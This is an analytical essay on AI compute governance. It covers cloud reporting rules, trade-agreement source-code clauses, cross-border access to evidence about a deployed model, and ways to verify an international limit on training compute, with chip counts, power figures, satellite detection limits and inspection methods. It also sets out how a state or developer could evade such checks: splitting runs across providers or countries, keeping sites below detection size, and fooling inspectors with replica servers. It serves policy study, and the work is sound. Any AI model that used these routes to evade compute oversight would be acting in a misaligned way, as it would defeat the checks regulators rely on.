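Rules on a provider's nationality change which government can use these records. Richardson and colleagues compared investment linked to American and Chinese operators abroad and found only American operators in 26 countries, only Chinese operators in eight, and both in five. If a customer in one of the 26 moved from Microsoft to a domestic provider, the US government could no longer order the provider to report or stop a training run. The host country would keep its authority over the site, and the new operator would not face conflicting orders from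 the US government.

Trade disputes have probably had little effect so far on where frontier models are trained. The EU's proposed cloud law covers what public bodies buy rather than where developers train, and Canada's higher subsidy for Canadian-owned providers mostly attracts smaller companies.

More national providers could still make it easier to evade reporting rules. A developer might start a training run with one cloud company and continue it with another, staying below the reporting threshold at each. Heim and colleagues think providers could catch this by also watching how fast a customer uses compute and by sharing information with one another. Providers that answer to rival governments would be reluctant to share that information, and the EU's Data Act already requires cloud companies to resist some foreign government requests for data they hold in Europe.

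Heim and colleagues propose that cloud providers report a foreign customer to the customer's own government, if that government is an ally and agrees to exchange information. A French start-up using an American cloud would then appear in French records first. This would ease the privacy conflict, but it depends on the kind of trust that disputes over cloud ownership have reduced. Developers could also move to a less strict country if only one required reporting.

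### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

Some trade agreements limit what a regulator can require a foreign software company to hand over. Article 19.16 of USMCA forbids a member country from demanding source code, or an algorithm expressed in that code, from companies from another member country as a condition of selling or using their software there. A regulator or court may still require the code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", provided it protects the code from unauthorized disclosure.

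The corresponding clause in the CPTPP covers only mass-market software, excludes software for critical infrastructure and does not mention algorithms, but it lacks USMCA's explicit exception for regulators. The trade agreement between the EU and the UK exempts courts, competition authorities and regulators that protect public safety online.

Source code clauses in trade agreements are meant to stop governments from forcing companies to give away their technology in return for market access. Critics reply that the clauses also protect companies from scrutiny. In a 2021 study for German consumer organisations, the Amsterdam legal scholar Kristina Irion argued that such a clause in a global agreement would restrict the EU's ability to regulate AI. One concern is that USMCA's exception for a "specific" examination may not cover a rule requiring every high-risk system to pass a code audit before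 sale. The exception also covers regulators and courts but not private auditors or researchers, whom lawmakers might want to use.

Defenders of a clause protecting source code can point out that an inspection of one named company clearly fits the exception. Their case is stronger for frontier models than for, say, software that scores loan applications, because an examiner learns about a large model mainly by testing it and reading training records. Weights are numbers that a training program produced, and it would be a stretch to call them source code. The clause would therefore obstruct only a minor part of a frontier evaluation.

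In 2023, the United States withdrew its support for clauses on data and on government demands for source code in the World Trade Organization's e-commerce talks, and the text that negotiators settled on in 2024 has no source-code clause. The EU and the United States have no trade agreement with such a clause, so the AI Office would not break one by demanding an American developer's code. Washington could still treat the demand as an unreasonable practice under Section 301, which does not require a treaty breach.

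### A model trained in Texas, served from Frankfurt and Mumbai, tested in London

Suppose an American company trains a model with 10^26 calculations in its own data centre in Texas. The UK institute tests it from London before release. The company then copies the weights to Frankfurt and Mumbai and sells access to the model to customers in the EU and India, including an Indian bank that uses it to handle payment questions.

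| Place | What is there | Who can require what | What may leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Training logs, earlier versions of the model, staff | American courts and investigators can compel records. The AI Office can demand them too, because the company sells in the EU | The company's own technical records, if it agrees or a regulator compels it |
| Frankfurt | A copy of the weights, European users' conversations | German data protection officials can investigate how the company handles conversations. An American warrant can also reach them | Conversations can go to London under the UK's adequacy decision, and to Texas if the company is certified under the EU-US framework or uses standard contract terms |
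| Mumbai | A copy of the weights, Indian users' conversations, payment records | The Reserve Bank can require records through the bank, and CERT-In can demand system logs | Most conversations, for now. A foreign copy of domestic payment data must be gone within a day |
| London | Test prompts and results | The UK institute can require nothing from the company | Results, as far as its agreement with the company allows |

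The EU's AI Office would have the same powers if the company served Europe entirely from Texas. The Frankfurt servers matter more to German data protection officials and to prosecutors who might want to seize equipment. India's CERT-In requires companies to keep system logs for 180 days and produce them on request, but it lets them store copies abroad.

Suppose the bank's assistant starts approving refunds that nobody requested, and a German insurer notices similar errors. The company's engineers in Texas can study the German conversations if the transfer conditions are met. The payment-data order prevents them from building a collection of the Indian ones unless the bank first removes the payment details, but those details may explain the fault. The engineers could instead work with staff in Mumbai to examine the records on servers there.

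The AI Office can order the company to hand over the German conversations, its analysis of the fault and the relevant training records. It can also demand any test report the company received from the British government, without asking that government. It would need the Reserve Bank's approval to get the Indian payment records, and it is less clear whether the company must report to Brussels an incident that happened wholly in India. The Reserve Bank can see every payment but has no equivalent power over training records in Texas. The British government may hold a test that revealed the same weakness before release, but it would need the company's permission to share it if their agreement says so.

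Only the company can assemble most of this evidence. Each government has to rely on the company's account of the parts it cannot see, and the company has an interest in making that account favorable.

India's position could become stronger in May 2027, when its privacy rules on large data holders and foreign states take effect. If the government then required the company to keep its Indian conversations in the country, Indian investigators could be sure of finding them, but the engineers in Texas and the examiners in Brussels could miss a pattern that appeared in both Indian and European conversations.

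### More legal holds, more scattered evidence

Localization gives more states some power over a model. India has no law like the EU's AI Act that lets it demand a frontier model's weights, but it can license a data centre in Mumbai, fine its operator or order it to preserve evidence, and it could stop the service there. A country with a small market gains even more, because a developer might ignore a threatened sales ban but not the loss of a billion-dollar site. It is also harder for one government to suppress an embarrassing finding when several states have some power over the same developer.

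However, control over a local data centre often does not give a country the evidence it needs. A data centre that runs inference has the finished weights, which can show what a model does, and users' conversations, which can show what went wrong. The earlier versions, training data and internal discussions that would show why it went wrong, or whether the company knew, stay at the developer's headquarters unless training itself moves. An investigator who seized the copy of the weights in Frankfurt would also need the software that runs it and people who understand it.

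Rules that forbid keeping a copy abroad cause most of the loss of evidence, rather than rules that require a copy at home. A duty of access like the one Denmark adopted for accounting records in 2015 would let regulators see the records without causing this loss. For AI incidents, such a duty could require a developer to keep logs for a fixed period, give them to regulators wherever users were affected, and let those regulators share them. The Reserve Bank's order instead bans foreign copies of payment records, so foreign examiners who might have recognised the fault cannot see them.

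## Verifying an AI agreement when compute is spread across countries

Governments that agreed to limit AI training would have to check one another's compliance. A regulator can threaten a company that refuses to open its records, but no government could order another to open its data centres. No such agreement exists, though researchers have proposed ways to verify one. They mostly suggest limiting the number of calculations in a training run, because the largest runs need equipment that is hard to hide.

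Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals from 2024 and 2025. Four of them would ban training above a set number of calculations, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27. A recent frontier training run takes around 10^26. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the checking into tracking new chips, finding hidden ones and watching what the declared ones do.

### The size of a forbidden run

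A simple division gives the number of chips a state would need to break a limit:

chips = total calculations ÷ (peak calculations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds)

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. Suppose a state secretly wants to complete a run of 10^27 calculations in 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. With chips that peak at 10^15 calculations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100, and a utilisation of 40%, the state would need about 320,000 chips. At a more typical 25% it would need about 510,000, but inspectors should plan for a cheating state competent enough to reach 40%.

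If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the site needs about 450 megawatts. With Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of about 1 kilowatt, it would need 320 megawatts. The table uses 1.4 kilowatts and 40% utilisation.

| Limit (calculations) | Chips for a 90-day run | Power | Chips for a one-year run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 450 MW | 79,000 | 110 MW |
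| 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 MW | 7,900 | 11 MW |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 790 | 1.1 MW |
| 10^24 | 320 | 0.45 MW | 79 | 0.11 MW |

A state willing to wait a year needs only a quarter of the chips. That delay would be a serious disadvantage in an open race, but it matters less if every competitor has stopped at the limit.

### Chip sales records

A few companies control AI chip production. TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors; SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory; and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think that inspectors could track each new chip from the factory to a data centre.

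Records of existing chips are incomplete. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but the large sites it had located held only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips would have no known owner even after more tracing. Those chips would be enough for three 90-day runs of 10^27 calculations, if someone could gather them at suitable sites.

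Trade policy makes the sales record less useful for verification because it encourages countries to make their own chips. The Ascend 910Cs that Huawei plans to make in 2026 would have a higher combined peak speed than the 320,000 chips in the example. American and Taiwanese companies have no record of where Huawei's chips go, so a treaty would need to give inspectors access to Chinese chip factories or to the factories' books.

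Smuggling makes chip sales records inaccurate. A chip recorded as sold to a Malaysian company may be running in China. Its owner has a reason to hide it that is unrelated to the agreement, since declaring it could mean admitting a breach of US export law. The agreement might need an amnesty for such chips, which the US government would find awkward to grant while prosecuting smugglers.

Even honest sellers lose track of their chips because distributors pass them to a large network of small resellers around the world, according to Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). Under US law, Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they know that the reseller plans to divert the chips. Avellar and Grunewald therefore rate the effectiveness of checking export documents as low.

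### Satellites and electricity records

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and would normally have large cooling towers, which are economic only above 5 to 10 megawatts. The chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have such towers. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same type of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

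Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a test in which a computer program sorted satellite images, finding every data centre above 10 megawatts but missing all four below that size. They acknowledge that a single study with four small sites is weak evidence, and intelligence agencies may do better. If the result is roughly right, satellites would probably spot a 90-day training run of 10^26 calculations but miss one of 10^25. A one-year run of 10^26, at about 11 megawatts, would be borderline.

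These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult.

Electricity records can help identify data centres, which draw nearly constant power day and night, whereas most businesses use less at night. But cryptocurrency mines have a similar pattern, and the United States alone has at least 137. Foreign inspectors would also need the grid company's cooperation, and its records would miss any power that developers generate on site.

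Localization can split compute into sites too small to notice in satellite images. The companies that supply India's subsidised pool, for example, provide an average of about 2,500 chips each. India publishes these figures, but a government that wanted to hide a similar pool would have a good chance of succeeding.

### Inspecting declared sites

Inspectors at a declared site would compare the serial numbers on the chips with a list of the chips that should be there. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates this as possible with current technology and names the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, as the usual model. However, inspections take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

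Inspectors can be fooled. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the American server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald describe it, the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check in advance who will meet them and test whether the equipment works.

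A cheaper method is to ask the owner to send in randomly chosen chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security would pick serial numbers from a central register, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. If the owner had diverted 10% of its chips, 30 random requests would have a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip. If it had diverted 1%, the bureau would need about 300 requests for a similar chance. The burden on owners would be small because data centres already replace faulty chips. Nobody has yet used the method to enforce export controls.

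Export licences help with verification, since the United States can make inspections a condition of a chip sale. A data centre that runs on Chinese chips would not need American permission and could refuse inspections. The export controls have given the United States a way to inspect some foreign sites, but also given China more reason to build sites that the United States cannot inspect.

Inspecting only declared sites is not enough. The IAEA relied heavily on routine inspections in the 1980s and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. It later began using a wider range of information about each state.

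### Records from the hardware

A list of chips does not show what those chips have computed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six mostly independent layers of checks, so that a state would have to defeat all of them to cheat.

| Layer | What it would provide | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | A signed log of the code and data that each chip has used | Early versions exist, but attackers could probably defeat them |
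| Network taps | A copy of the data that chips exchange, to compare with the declared work | Mostly designs |
| Power meters and other sensors | Evidence of whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did | Mostly designs, and needs a separate trusted cluster |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Ready to use |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between staff accounts | Ready to use |
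| National intelligence | Secret information about any of the above | In use for other purposes |

With the sensor layer, a state would first declare what had been trained on a cluster, and with which code and data. Inspectors would choose parts of the run, repeat them on a small cluster that both sides trusted, and check whether the results matched. They would then use the power readings to estimate the total computation. If the declared run accounted for only 60% of that total, the state would have to explain the rest.

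States would also want to keep their models secret. Some chips can run an agreed program on encrypted data and release only the result, such as "pass" or "fail". The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. But Baker and colleagues think the security features of current AI chips are unlikely to withstand a determined state. They cite a graduate student who broke one of Intel's certified security components with a laptop in 2020. There could be millions of chips with such flaws to replace.

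Trade disputes make verification harder because each side distrusts the other's suppliers. Chinese inspectors would have to trust logs from American chips, and American inspectors would have to trust logs from Huawei chips. Baker and colleagues suggest separate monitoring devices that both sides have examined. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a way to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster without relying on a processor that both sides trust. The method does not address undeclared chips.

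Checks that rely on people need little new technology, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A whistleblower programme would probably work better in a private American company than in a Chinese military laboratory, so rivals that both adopted one would not get equal assurance of each other's compliance.

### The dispute over tracking American chips

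Location checks are the part of this technology closest to wide use, and they are already a trade issue. A server at a known place sends a chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with its own secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 2 milliseconds means the chip is within 200 kilometres of the server. A chip in Shenzhen could not reply to a server in Singapore, about 2,600 kilometres away, in less than about 26 milliseconds. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is far away, because network congestion can also cause delays.

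Researchers have tested a basic version of the check on the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own for Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Someone could still cheat by taking over one of the servers, and the check does not work while a chip is in a warehouse or on a ship.

The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would require security measures on exported AI chips to detect diversion. When China's internet regulator, the CAC, summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip on July 31, 2025, it cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and claims that Nvidia's chips could be located and shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or "kill switches". The bill was meant to stop smuggling, but it also gave Beijing a reason to discourage purchases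 of the H20.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. The U.S. House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously that month. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors it, said in November that Nvidia staff had told him privately that the company could do what the bill requires, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff did not put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

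The Chip Security Act does not necessarily require location signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the Commerce Department could choose periodic audits instead, and that owners who expected an audit could move their chips first. Rehman is a blogger with no legal background, but the committee's text uses the word "periodic". The department would have up to a year to impose the first requirements.

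Congress is considering chip controls as part of its annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed on December 3 to add three export-control bills. He was the last lawmaker whose approval congressional leaders needed. The main bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The package probably also includes the Chip Security Act, which was among three bills under consideration for the Senate's version in November. Congress had not published the final text as of December 4. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggests that President Trump may have to bargain over the package.

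Avellar and Grunewald argue that export enforcement is a good place to test methods that a later AI agreement could use. That is a fair point about the engineering, but a check that an American company runs for the American government is a poor starting point for one China would accept. A treaty version would need servers that both sides control, and probably a guarantee that nobody could use the system to switch chips off.

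### One state, two rivals or ten

If one state held nearly all the chips, an agreement would amount to that state's promise to restrain itself. The United States is closer to this position than any other country. Such a state could easily check its own companies, but other governments would have to persuade it to let them inspect them. Countries that host key suppliers, such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, would have some leverage.

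In an agreement between two rivals, each can demand the same access it grants, and neither has to persuade a third party. But each also has the most to gain from cheating and the least trust in the other's equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten leave aside how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, which may be the hardest part.

If ten states each inspected all the others, they would need 90 sets of inspection arrangements, so they would probably create a shared body like the IAEA. They would also have to count compute across borders, because a limit applied to each country or site separately would miss a training run split among several. If ten allies split the 320,000 chips equally, each would have a 45-megawatt site that could do only a tenth of the banned run on its own in 90 days. Slow links between countries make a split run inefficient today, but developers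 are finding ways to train with less communication.

The argument for concentrating AI hardware in fewer countries is that fewer governments have to agree and fewer sites need monitoring. Baker and colleagues list export controls and energy policy among the ways to keep this hardware in cooperative states, since any country outside the agreement could break the agreed limit itself or rent its chips to a member. Concentration would also let a few governments halt chip production if an agreement collapsed.

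Advocates of spreading compute more widely argue that states will not support rules that leave them permanently dependent. At a UN-backed AI safety summit in Bridgetown in November 2026, Barbadian prime minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed shared regional pools of GPUs, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A state with its own chips could bargain over the rules and would have less reason to fear that the leading powers will use an agreement to keep it out. That fear is reasonable because Washington has already used export controls on chips as a bargaining tool.

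How much these positions conflict depends heavily on the limit. A regional pool of 3,000 H100s would take about 26 years to complete 10^27 calculations, so under a limit at that level inspectors could largely ignore it. Governments could therefore spread a lot of compute for inference and small training runs without making a high limit much harder to verify. But the same pool could reach 10^25 in just over three months, and one of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would monitor any cluster faster than 16 H100s, which would bring almost every pool under inspection. Spreading compute without complicating verification would also become harder over time, because better training methods reduce the calculations needed for a given ability, and the limit would have to fall to keep up.

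### Where diplomacy stood in early December 2026

Governments discussed AI safety repeatedly in the autumn of 2026, but they have not agreed on any way to check training or chips.

| Date | Event | Result | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 25 | Trump and Xi in Washington | A dialogue on AI risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents | Not in the published commitments |
| November 9 | Paris Call | Nine governments and nine companies promise shared evaluation methods and incident reports | Named as a priority, without checks on compute |
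| November 19 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | "Minimum guardrails" for AI | No public detail |
| November 23 and 24 | UN Secretary-General António Guterres in Bridgetown and at the Security Council | A request for a framework within a year | Part of the request |

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and Chinese government statements on the September agreement, which describe the dialogue and the channel in almost the same words. The statements differ mainly on the name, since Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "AI". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The channel could later help with verification, for instance if one side wanted to ask about a suspicious site, but the other side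 would not have to answer.

After the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The agreement would also be very hard to verify, because a weapon's software gives no outward sign of who approved a strike. On the same trip, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

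The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Dutch government, calls for "tangible and immediate results" in verification and three other areas. Its commitments cover model testing, independent evaluators and warnings about serious incidents. The nine governments include France, the UK, Japan and Canada, but not the United States or China, which have most of the world's AI compute. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

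Guterres came closest to asking for verification when he told the Security Council that countries should agree on independent oversight and common methods to "evaluate and verify risks" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). But verifying a model's risks is different from counting a state's chips, and he did not propose a limit on training. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to work toward the one-year deadline (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026).

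Tariff talks helped get the United States and China, the two largest AI powers, to discuss the technology. On September 20, officials who negotiate trade, including Bessent, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, also discussed AI in New York, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The summit five days later produced the incident channel and a pledge to work on tariff cuts for $30 billion of goods (Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). The leaders might not have met without the trade truce.

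The trade results were much more specific than the AI results. In September China promised to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and again in 2028, while the AI dialogue got only a deadline for its next meeting. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen the leaders discussed roughly $60 billion in tariff reductions and agreed to maintain a trade truce that expires in January. Trade negotiators may have crowded out arms-control and AI specialists, but neither government had publicly offered to let the other inspect its data centres, so it is hard to show that tariffs displaced a verification deal.

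Linking trade to AI verification carries a risk for any later agreement, because inspectors would be counting chips, which Washington also trades for concessions. Washington tightened its rules on Chinese companies' remote access to chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, and the talks survived. But if China gave American inspectors a full list of its data centres, the Commerce Department could use it to decide which ones to cut off. Beijing would probably want Washington to promise not to use the information for export controls, and the 2026 statements contain no such promise.
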